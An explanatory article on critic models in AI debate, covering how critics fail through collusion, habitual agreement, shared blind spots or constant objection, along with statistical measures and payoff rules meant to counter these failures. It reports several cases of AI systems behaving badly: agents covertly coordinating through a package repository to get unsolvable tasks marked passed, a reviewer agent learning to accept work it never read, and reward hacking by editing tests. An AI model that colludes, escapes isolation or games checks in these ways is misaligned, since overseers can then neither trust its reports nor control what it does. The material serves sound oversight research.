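# Critic models in AI debate: preventing collusion and discounting critics that always object

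## Debate with a critic, and two ways the critic can fail

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check unaided. One model gives an answer, a second model argues about it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training systems more capable than the people who oversee them, a problem that researchers now call scalable oversight. The second model doesn't help the judge if it agrees with every answer or objects to every answer.

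The proposer is the model that gives and defends the answer; it is sometimes called the debater, the generator, the prover or Alice. The critic, or Bob, is the model that comments on the answer. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. The proposer writes one that keeps a running maximum, which starts at zero and is replaced whenever a larger number appears. The program returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, and it works on most lists people would think to try. The critic objects with the list −5, −2, −8. No number in it exceeds zero, so the program returns 0, which is not in the list. The judge might not have thought to try negative numbers, but can trace the three steps by hand and rule against the program.

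The hope behind debate is that most disputes can end this way, with a check much easier than the original work. Irving and colleagues claimed that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, though they said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They argued by analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A computer can quickly find answers to problems in the class P, and can quickly check answers to problems in the class NP, however long those answers take to find. Similarly, a supervisor who can recognise a good answer on sight can oversee more than one who has to produce the answer first. Some answers, though, contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice, so another agent must point it out, and the first agent needs a chance to reply in case the second is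 wrong. With perfect play on both sides and enough turns, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach that far.

A debate can stay short because it follows a single line of argument. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. Each picks the point most likely to defeat the other's argument instead of listing everything there is to say about beaches and weather. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe the same idea as zooming in on one flaw after another until what remains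 is simple enough for a human to judge. In the 2018 game, both agents stated an answer of their own. In several recent experiments, one model instead gives the answer and the other criticizes it, as in the program example.

The judge's ruling matters most during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each of which receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In debate, the judge provides the score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked a weaker judge model for eight independent votes on each exchange. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each side could gain only if the other lost. A single model played both roles under different instructions and learned from both (self-play). The researchers kept the judge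 fixed and used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training.

When there is no answer key, the model learns from the judge's mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. With enough training, a model may also learn which flaws the judge tends to miss. This is reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor performance on the true goal. Li and colleagues mention the familiar example of a coding system that edits the test cases so that they always pass.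 Kenton and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained a proposer against their judge without a critic. The reward kept rising while the answers became less accurate.

To see what a critic adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison. In the original form, the judge could question the consultant, and the experimenters made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), later experiments with human and model judges found that judges are less accurate under this form of consultancy than under debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) conceded that this is a weak baseline, because the consultant is so often assigned a wrong answer. Open consultancy, in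 which the model defends an answer it chose itself, is a fairer comparison.

Even so, a judge who hears only one side tends to go along with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The discussion under Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, includes an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the stronger Opus 4.6's answers to visual logic puzzles and, under consultancy, accepted every one. Its accuracy was therefore 60.8%, the share of answers the consultant got right.

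### Two failures at opposite ends of one scale

That judge needed a critic who would object to wrong answers but not to right ones. At the extremes, a critic can fail by never objecting or by always objecting. Given 100 programs, of which 70 work, the first critic agrees 100 times and the second objects 100 times. Neither critic's verdicts help the judge tell working programs from broken ones, so the chance that a given program works is still 70%, the same as before the critic spoke.

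A judge who understands this will ignore the verdict and is then back in consultancy. One who trusts the verdict does worse, accepting all 30 faulty programs in the first case and rejecting all 70 sound ones in the second. An intermediate rate of objection does not help by itself. If the critic objects to half of the programs at random, it will object on average to 35 that work and 15 that do not, so 70% of the programs it objects to are sound, the same share as in the full set. The verdict is useful only when the critic objects to a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, and simple statistics can measure that difference.

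Both failures also undermine training. If the critic always agrees, the proposer in effect trains against the judge alone and has just as much room for reward hacking. A critic that always objects may lower the proposer's score, but if it lowers the scores of good and bad answers by the same amount, good answers gain no advantage and the algorithm has nothing new to learn from. Kenton and colleagues came close to this in preliminary runs with no limit on critique length. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all prompts because the judge favoured long arguments. A proposer that loses almost every time, whether its answer is right or wrong, learns little from losing.

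A critic could learn to object too much if it is rewarded for defeating the proposer. Undue agreement has at least three possible causes, which are less obvious.

### Why a critic agrees when it should not

The most literal cause is a deal between the agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration between AI agents to get around a designer's rules or aims, and counts direct messages between the agents as its explicit form. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside debate. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation turned a package repository into a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and used it to coordinate an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the evaluation's tasks had no solution,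 and outside investigators concluded that the agents wanted the scorer to mark these as passed anyway. The case is evidence that models can work together to defeat a check, but none of these agents was a critic in a debate, so it doesn't show how often a critic would do the same.

The payoffs can also give debaters a reason to collude. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but decided that this would probably make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to test the debaters against, so both could earn the reward by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

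A critic can also learn to agree out of habit, without exchanging messages or intending to deceive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI systems can collude without their developers intending it, because they may learn that colluding benefits them. In the game that Luo and colleagues study, two agents each complete a task and then review the other's work, over ten episodes. The rule allows an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. The score, however, depends on whether the verdict matched the facts, and the other agent's work is right in 87% of episodes. A matching verdict earns ten points, so always accepting averages 8.7 points and always rejecting averages 1.3. By the fourth episode, one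 agent had written itself a note not to reject automatically just because the log was missing, and from then on it accepted. Most of the work it accepted was correct, but the 13% that is wrong now also gets accepted unexamined.

Training could erode a critic's skill more gradually, a concern Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. Once two debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to expose and could lose the ability to expose them. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while.

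The remaining cause is that proposer and critic may make the same mistake, even with no deal between them and no reward for agreeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models err together, and more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, which is a problem for using one strong model to check another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from checking code, so the figure may not carry over. The similarity is greatest in self-play, where the same model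 writes the answer and reviews it. A model that overlooks negative numbers when writing a program may overlook them again when reviewing it, though a second look with different instructions will sometimes catch the mistake.

A critic may agree with a wrong answer because the models have struck a bargain, because each has learned the habit from its own rewards, or because the critic cannot see the error. The transcript looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Cutting the channel between the models prevents a bargain but does not remove a learned habit. Better rewards can undo the habit, but they are not enough by themselves to make a critic notice an error it is unable to see. If that critic is rewarded only for objecting, it may invent a flaw, which moves it towards the opposite failure of always objecting.

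### What the critic concludes and what it offers as proof

So far the critic has contributed only its stance, which is whether it agrees or objects. The reasons it gives can be useful even when its stance is uninformative. Suppose a critic always objects. It objects to the faulty program by giving the list −5, −2, −8 as a counterexample. If the proposer then repairs the program so that the running maximum starts from the first number in the list, the critic objects again, perhaps because the program fails on an empty list, which the task ruled out. A judge who tests both objections will act on the first and dismiss the second, without having to trust the critic.

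A critic that always objects is more useful to the judge than one that always agrees, provided that the judge can check its reasons. For example, one failing input is enough to refute a program, but a program that passes a hundred inputs may still fail on the next.

People do seem able to benefit from the reasons alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned two copies of a model to opposite sides of scientific and technological questions. The copies had to disagree whatever the truth was, so the judge could learn nothing from the disagreement itself. Human judges still improved, from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, while those who heard a single consultant did not. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4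 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Much therefore depends on how the judge handles an objection. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat the critic's stance as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony and merely summarise it. In two of their five pairings of models, the judge did markedly less checking of its own once a critic joined, and debate brought no benefit. False objections can also make a judge distrust a valid one. In the experiments behind Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, the critics could not reason privately before writing, and they often went through a few supposed flaws, realised that these were not flaws, and only then found a real one. By then, the researchers report, the judge was very suspicious of the critic, even when the last flaw was real.

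## How to tell whether a critic's objections carry information

How suspicious a judge should be of a critic depends on two rates. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong answers to which the critic objects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right answers to which it objects. Youden's J measures the gap between the two rates, which is zero for a critic that always objects, never objects or objects at random:

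J = h − f

W. J. Youden proposed this figure in 1950 to summarise medical tests, where disease corresponds to a wrong answer and a positive result to an objection. J is 1 for a critic that objects to every wrong answer and no right ones, and negative for a critic that objects to a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

To know how far a single objection should move the judge, one needs the likelihood ratio, h / f. This is how many times more often the critic objects to a wrong answer than to a right one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form here:

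odds of error after an objection = odds of error before it × h / f

Suppose the proposer gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. If a critic objects to all 100, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so the ratio of the two is 1 and an objection leaves the chance of error at 30%. A more selective critic objects to 24 of the wrong answers (a hit rate of 0.8) and 7 of the right ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.1). Its ratio is 8, so an objection moves the odds of error from 30 to 70 up to 240 to 70, a 77% chance. Counting gives the same result, since 24 of its 31 objections are correct. A harsh critic objects to 27 wrong answers and 56 right ones. It catches more errors than the selective critic, but its ratio is only 1.125, so an objection from it raises the chance of error to only about 33%.

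| Critic | Objections to 30 wrong answers | Objections to 70 right answers | J | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 30 | 70 | 0 | 1 | 30% | never agrees |
| Selective | 24 | 7 | 0.7 | 8 | 77% | 9% |
| Harsh | 27 | 56 | 0.1 | 1.125 | 33% | 18% |
| Reticent | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | no upper limit | 100% | 28% |
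| Contrary | 6 | 49 | −0.5 | 0.29 | 11% | 53% |

The harsh and the reticent critic have the same J, but the judge should treat them very differently. The reticent critic rarely objects and is always right when it does. The harsh critic's objections carry almost no information, but its rare agreement carries some, since only 3 of the 17 answers it agrees with are wrong.

The contrary critic has a negative J. It misleads a judge who takes its verdicts at face value, because an answer it attacks is more likely to be right than one it accepts. If the judge reverses every verdict, the same critic has a hit rate of 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 and a J of 0.5. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, made this point about crowd workers, people who label data online for small payments. A worker who flips the labels is still informative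 once someone notices. Reversing an AI critic's verdicts is safe only while the critic stays contrary, and a critic that learns from the judge's rulings has a strong incentive to change.

An objection also becomes weaker evidence of an error as the proposer improves. If only 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the selective critic objects to 40 of them and to 95 of the 950 right ones. About 70% of its objections are now false, even though it still objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A judge who relies on the critic's earlier record of being right three times in four will reject many correct answers.

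### Scores that can flatter a useless critic

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to whether a critic's stance is informative. On the same 100 answers, a critic that always agrees is 70% accurate and the harsh critic is 41% accurate, though only the harsh critic's stance carries any information. Raykar and Yu attribute the problem to the mix of cases, which affects accuracy but not J. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures are interchangeable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used an equivalent formula to predict the combined error rates of seven judge models from their published accuracies, before collecting any data.

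Debate researchers often report macro-F1 instead. For each verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often that verdict is correct) and recall (how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "right" and the F1 for "wrong". The judge that accepted every answer under consultancy had an accuracy of 60.8%, but Elasky and colleagues give its macro-F1 as 0.378, because its F1 was 0.756 for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

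Macro-F1 penalises a judge or critic for always giving the same verdict. But a commenter on the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that it also favours whichever classifier gives the more balanced mix of verdicts, even if both are guessing. The scores on the 100 answers show this bias. A critic that objects on a coin toss scores about 0.48, and one that always agrees scores 0.41. The harsh critic scores lowest, at 0.40, although it is the only one of the three with a J above zero.

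Elasky and colleagues checked whether the objection explained their results. In one pairing of models on programming problems, the judge accepted 79% of answers under debate and 86% under consultancy. Random verdicts with those acceptance rates would have scored 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one point, but the measured gap was 14 points. They also recalculated their results with J, and debate still had an advantage in all five pairings where they had claimed one.

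The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when each takes the value 0 or 1. Write a for the number of wrong answers the critic objects to, b for the right answers it objects to, c for the wrong answers it accepts and d for the right answers it accepts. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

This gives 0.69 for the selective critic and 0.12 for the harsh one. For a critic that always gives the same verdict, the formula is zero divided by zero, which researchers count as zero. MCC always has the same sign as J, but unlike J it changes with the share of wrong answers in the test, so MCC values from different test sets are hard to compare.

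### Testing a critic on known answers

The direct way to measure h and f is to show the critic answers that the tester already knows to be right or wrong. Raykar and Yu describe this as common practice in crowdsourcing, where employers mix items with known labels into a worker's tasks. For a critic, the tester would collect questions with trusted solutions, pair some with right answers and others with wrong ones, and count the objections to each kind.

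A better version shows the critic each question twice, in separate sessions, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Proposers make most of their mistakes on hard questions, so on ordinary work a critic could get a positive J by objecting whenever the question looks hard, without reading the answer. On paired items, such a critic gives the same verdict both times, so its J is zero.

Small tests leave a lot of doubt. With 50 wrong and 50 right answers, the standard error of J, a measure of how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is

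√(h(1 − h)/50 + f(1 − f)/50)

The standard error for the selective critic is 0.07, so a measured J of 0.7 puts the true value between about 0.56 and 0.84. The harsh critic has the same standard error, so its measured J of 0.1 gives a range from −0.04 to 0.24. Fifty items of each kind are therefore too few to distinguish it from a critic that objects at random. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the difference is clear. Pairing also helps a little. Suppose that in 50 pairs the harsh critic objects only to the wrong answer 7 times, only to the right answer twice, and otherwise treats both alike. J is still 0.1, but the standard error drops to 0.06 because the question's difficulty affects both answers in a pair. The formula fails at the extremes. It gives a standard error of zero for a critic that objects to all 100 items, though 50 objections out of 50 are still compatible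 with a true objection rate of about 94%.

These errors grow when someone uses the critic to estimate how good the proposer is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw share of answers a model judge passes is generally a biased estimate of the true share, and notes that most evaluations give no confidence interval. The same applies to a critic. Its overall objection rate equals f plus J times the share of wrong answers, so subtracting f and dividing by J gives that share. The harsh critic objects to 83% of answers, and (0.83 − 0.8) / 0.1 gives the correct 30%. But if its false-alarm rate had been measured as 0.75 instead of 0.8, an ordinary error with 50 items, the estimate would be 53%. The same 0.05 error with the selective critic gives 35%.

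A large test can still mislead if the critic can recognise the test items. Planted errors often look unlike real ones, because people who insert bugs by hand tend to insert obvious ones. A critic that objects to these and lets everything else pass would have a J of 1 on the test and 0 on real work. The critic need not intend this, since crude errors are easier to find. The proposer's own mistakes are better test material. Better still, the tester can pick answers at random from ordinary work and have a trusted expert check them after the critic has given its verdict, so that nothing marks them as test items beforehand. This takes a lot of the expert's time, because if 95% of answers are right, the expert has to check about 1,000 to find 50 wrong ones.

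A critic's error rates measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. In medicine, this problem is called spectrum bias, where a diagnostic test performs differently from clinic to clinic because each sees a different mix of patients. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a rate measured on one agent doesn't generally carry over to the next. It recommends correcting a judge's scores only where the calibration data cover the new case, and otherwise reporting a range. Error rates can also change with the judge's instructions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* produced judges with high error rates, without changing the models, by withholding the reference answer. A critic in a debate normally has no reference answer, so a test that supplies one will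 overstate its accuracy.

A measurement of the critic can become outdated during training because both the critic and the proposer change. A critic rewarded for objecting may object more readily than it did when it was tested. The proposer's changes also matter. If it learns to avoid the 24 errors that the selective critic catches but keeps making the 6 that the critic misses, the critic's hit rate on the remaining errors is zero, while it still objects to one right answer in ten. Its J falls from 0.7 to −0.1 even though the critic itself has not changed.

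Adding reviewers may not solve this. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of models that learn to exploit their judges through self-play, proves that if some feature of an answer pushes every judge's chance of accepting it towards certainty, the panel's chance of accepting it also approaches certainty. The proof applies to any voting rule that accepts an answer when every judge does and never rejects an answer because it received an extra vote in favour. The tester has to keep measuring as training goes on, using new errors from the current proposer.

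### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

The tasks that most need oversight may have no trusted answers to test critics against. Several critics can then partly substitute for an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced a similar problem with medical records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when observers had noted different things about the same patient and nobody knew the truth.

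Their procedure alternates between estimating how reliable each rater is and estimating which items are wrong. It can start by provisionally accepting the majority verdict on each item and calculating each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate against those verdicts. It then uses these rates in Bayes' rule to recompute the probability that each item is wrong, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable. It uses the new probabilities to update the rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

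This can work because accurate critics agree with one another more than chance would predict. Two selective critics who err independently both object to 19.9% of the 100 answers on average. If their objections had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be 9.6%. The excess equals

p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where p is the share of wrong answers and J₁ and J₂ belong to the two critics. One pair of critics can't show which of them deserves the credit. Three critics make three pairs, and from the three excesses one can work out how the critics' Js compare. A critic that always objects has an excess of zero with everyone and gives itself away without any answer key.

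Agreement alone cannot distinguish a panel of good critics from a panel of contrary ones, because all the products in the formula stay the same if every J changes sign. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to model judges, resolves the ambiguity in favor of the majority. This is reasonable if most of the panel is better than chance.

Raykar and Yu built their "spammer score" on the same estimates. A spammer is a worker who labels items without looking at them, and the score is J squared, from 0 for a spammer to 1 for a perfect worker. They square J so that workers who flip their labels also score well, because the procedure can flip those labels back. Their algorithm initially treats every worker as a likely spammer, using a prior that pulls each worker's J towards zero. It removes workers whose labels don't overcome this prior, re-estimates the true labels from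 the rest and repeats. This would easily remove a critic that always objects, but it could also remove one that disagrees for good reason. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out supposed spammers distorts the distribution of labels.

Both methods assume that raters' errors are independent given the truth, and colluding critics violate that assumption. Suppose two critics share one coin toss per answer and both object on heads, while a third reads the answers carefully. The first two always agree with each other, and they agree with the third no more often than chance predicts. Under the best fit to these verdicts, the coin toss is the truth, the two colluders are perfectly accurate and the careful critic is the spammer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, describes methods that filter out colluding workers as outliers, but these help little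 when the honest critic is the outlier.

Collusion isn't even necessary, since models that make the same mistakes by nature have the same effect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how bad this is. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

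9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Measures of disagreement cannot flag these errors, because a unanimous panel shows no disagreement whether it is right or wrong.

The Dawid–Skene procedure did not solve the problem. On this dataset it was correct on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a plain majority vote at 72.0%. On a different reasoning task it did slightly better than the vote, 89.5% against 88.7%. Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Error correlations averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.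 Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Some of the items are ambiguous even to people, and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact figures may not carry over to critics looking for bugs in code. Still, a judge who hears two selective critics object and multiplies their likelihood ratios, 8 × 8, will put the chance of error at 96%. If the second critic has the same blind spots and false alarms as the first, the correct figure is still 77%.

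### Paying critics for agreement beyond chance

Agreement between critics can be used to set rewards as well as to estimate error rates. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to make honest reporting profitable when nobody can check the reports. The obvious rule, paying two critics whenever their verdicts match, fails because two critics that object to everything match on all of the 100 answers and earn more than two selective critics, which match on about 78%.

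Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way round this in 2013, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain and extend. Each critic reviews several answers, and only some of these overlap. The critics earn one point if they match on an answer both have reviewed. They lose one point if the first critic's verdict on a second answer matches the other critic's verdict on a third. Two critics that object to everything gain a point and lose it again. Two selective critics match 78% of the time on the same answer and 57% of the time on different ones, and so earn about 0.21 points on average. If the critics err independently, the expected payment is

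2p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

so a critic whose own J is zero earns nothing on average, however good its partner is. For two possible verdicts, no other pair of strategies pays more than honesty. Two critics that both reverse every verdict earn just as much, for the same reason as before.

The guarantee holds only if the critics have nothing else to agree about. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, challenged this assumption with the example of students grading each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length and spelling mistakes at a glance, and can grade on those without reading it. Similarly, suppose half of the proposer's answers are long, length is unrelated to correctness, and both critics object to the long ones. Their verdicts always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers, so each critic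 earns 0.5 points, more than double the 0.21 that honest critics earn.

Gao and colleagues proved that if a payment rule uses only the reports, and the designer doesn't know in advance how the participants' information is distributed, there are always some settings where honest reporting pays every participant less than another equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy.) In experiments, people reported truthfully in several studies that Gao and colleagues cite, but settled on uninformative reports in another. Language models can settle on uninformative reports without any agreement between them. If training has given two critics the same bias against long answers, the payment rule will reinforce it.

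Work since 2025 has applied peer prediction to language models. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models review a generator's response and earn rewards for agreeing with one another, and the generator learns to satisfy the majority. Of these designs, this is the closest to a panel of critics. An error shared by the reviewers could also do the most harm here, because the generator would learn to produce it. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) replaces simple matching with an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one report reveals about another.

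*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports the largest experiments. Its method works on whole written answers instead of yes/no verdicts. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in log probability. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help you predict both the right answer and other people's mistakes, while a liar can't.

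To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter judge model directly which answers were good gave a worse training signal. The method resisted deception better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it depends heavily on what it reads, and an honest answer helps it far more than a deceptive one. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores correlated slightly negatively with correctness. Averaged over domains, scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and hardly at all in the humanities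 (0.02), and were negatively correlated with it in general knowledge (−0.56).

Their theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and they say that collusion needs further research. In a first test, they used four copies of one model and told one, two or three to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored lower than honesty when one copy deceived, but higher when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher when two deceived, and the evidence was mixed when three did. So with a weaker expert, it may take more colluders to defeat the scheme. The group was small, though, and the copies were following instructions to deceive rather than looking for the highest-scoring way to do it.

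One partial defence is to stop rewarding agreement that comes from a known shortcut. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) deals with crowd workers who agree with each other because they secretly paste in a chatbot's labels. The employer also generates labels with a chatbot, and pays only for agreement that those labels don't explain. The same adjustment would catch critics that object to long answers. Among long answers, these critics always agree, whether they are judging the same answer or different ones, so they get no reward. But the designer has to guess the shortcut first, which is hard if it is a blind spot that every available model shares.

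Gao and colleagues prefer direct checks. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random fraction of the essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those and a flat payment on the rest. Since no student's payment depends on any other student, they gain nothing by coordinating, and honest effort is each student's best strategy whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues also proved that this scheme needs fewer trusted grades than a combination of checks and peer prediction, for every applicable peer-prediction rule that they knew of. For AI critics, this means that a small supply of expert verdicts is probably better used for direct checks than for supporting payments for agreement. Direct checks do require experts who can get the answer right at least some of the time.

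### What a low weight should not discard

All of these methods assign a weight to the critic's stance. The harsh critic's weight is close to zero, so a judge who applied it mechanically would ignore the critic and lose any information in its objections. Suppose the 100 answers are programs. The harsh critic objects to 27 of the 30 faulty ones, and for 18 of those it supplies an input on which the program really fails. For the 56 sound programs it objects to, it can only supply inputs that the program handles correctly.

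A judge who runs the inputs can be certain that 18 programs are faulty, regardless of the critic's record. The other 65 objections fail the check, which is also informative. Of these, 9 concern faulty programs, so the chance of error falls from 33% before the check to 14% after an objection fails.

A weak judge will make mistakes in checking. If it wrongly accepts the counterexample against 6 of the sound programs, it upholds 24 objections, of which 18 are correct. The hit rate is then 0.6 and the false-alarm rate about 0.09, so J is 0.51, compared with 0.1 for the critic's stance alone. A tester can measure J after the judge's check on the same known answers by counting only the objections the judge upholds. If the judge merely repeats the critic's argument without running the input, as some judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues tended to do, it upholds every objection and J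 is 0.1 again.

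## A critic paid when the proposer loses: zero-sum debate

A judge can check only the objections a critic makes, so the critic needs a motive for making good ones. The original debate proposal rewards the critic when the proposer loses. If the judge's ruling earns the proposer a reward r between 0 and 1, the critic receives 1 − r. Irving and colleagues described the same rule with scores from −1 to 1, where one debater receives a and the other −a. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), an early test with language models, the two debaters' rewards in each round added up to one.

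Under this rule, no deal can leave both players better off. Suppose they agree to behave differently, and the proposer's reward moves from r to r′. The proposer gains r′ − r, and the critic gains

(1 − r′) − (1 − r) = −(r′ − r)

so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The same holds on average when the players or the judge act partly at random.

Suppose the judge would accept the program that fails on lists of negative numbers with probability 0.9 if the critic kept quiet, and with probability 0.1 if the critic produced the list −5, −2, −8. By keeping quiet, the critic would lose 0.8 points on average. The proposer could offer to throw a later debate in return, but the two debates together award exactly two points, so a favour large enough to make up the critic's loss cancels the proposer's gain. The critic would do better to expose the bug now and still collect the favour later, and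 a proposer that foresees this has no reason to offer it. Irving and colleagues concluded that letting agents remember past debates does not change optimal play, because a player can always do at least as well by treating each debate as a separate game.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly. The zero-sum payoff removes the equilibria that last because both players profit from a wrong answer, but not those in which the judge is easy to fool or the critic cannot find the flaw.

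### Rules under which both players can win

Rules that seem friendlier can make deals between the proposer and critic profitable again. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík (2020) starts from a debate in which the critic earns 1 point and the proposer 0 if the judge thinks the critic has found a flaw, and the scores are reversed otherwise. He then considers rewarding both sides when both propose a good solution, and penalising both when the debate ends inconclusively. Both changes would probably improve a discussion between people.

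In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. To put figures on both players' rewards, suppose that the debate is otherwise even. The critic wins half the time if it keeps quiet, and 55% of the time if it speaks and the judge follows the explanation. Each player then expects 0.5 points if the critic keeps quiet, and the following if it speaks:

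| If the judge is confused | Critic's reward | Proposer's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, half a point each | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| Both lose | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

The critic gains by pointing out a fatal flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but does slightly better by staying silent if confusion counts as a loss for both. A critic likely to lose anyway would still have an incentive to speak, but speaking lowers the pair's combined score by a tenth of a point. The proposer can therefore compensate the critic for its silence with favours in later debates and still come out ahead.

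Kovařík and Carey had described this incentive a year earlier in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Kovařík advises designers to imagine the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and to be wary of any change that would give such people a conflict of interest.

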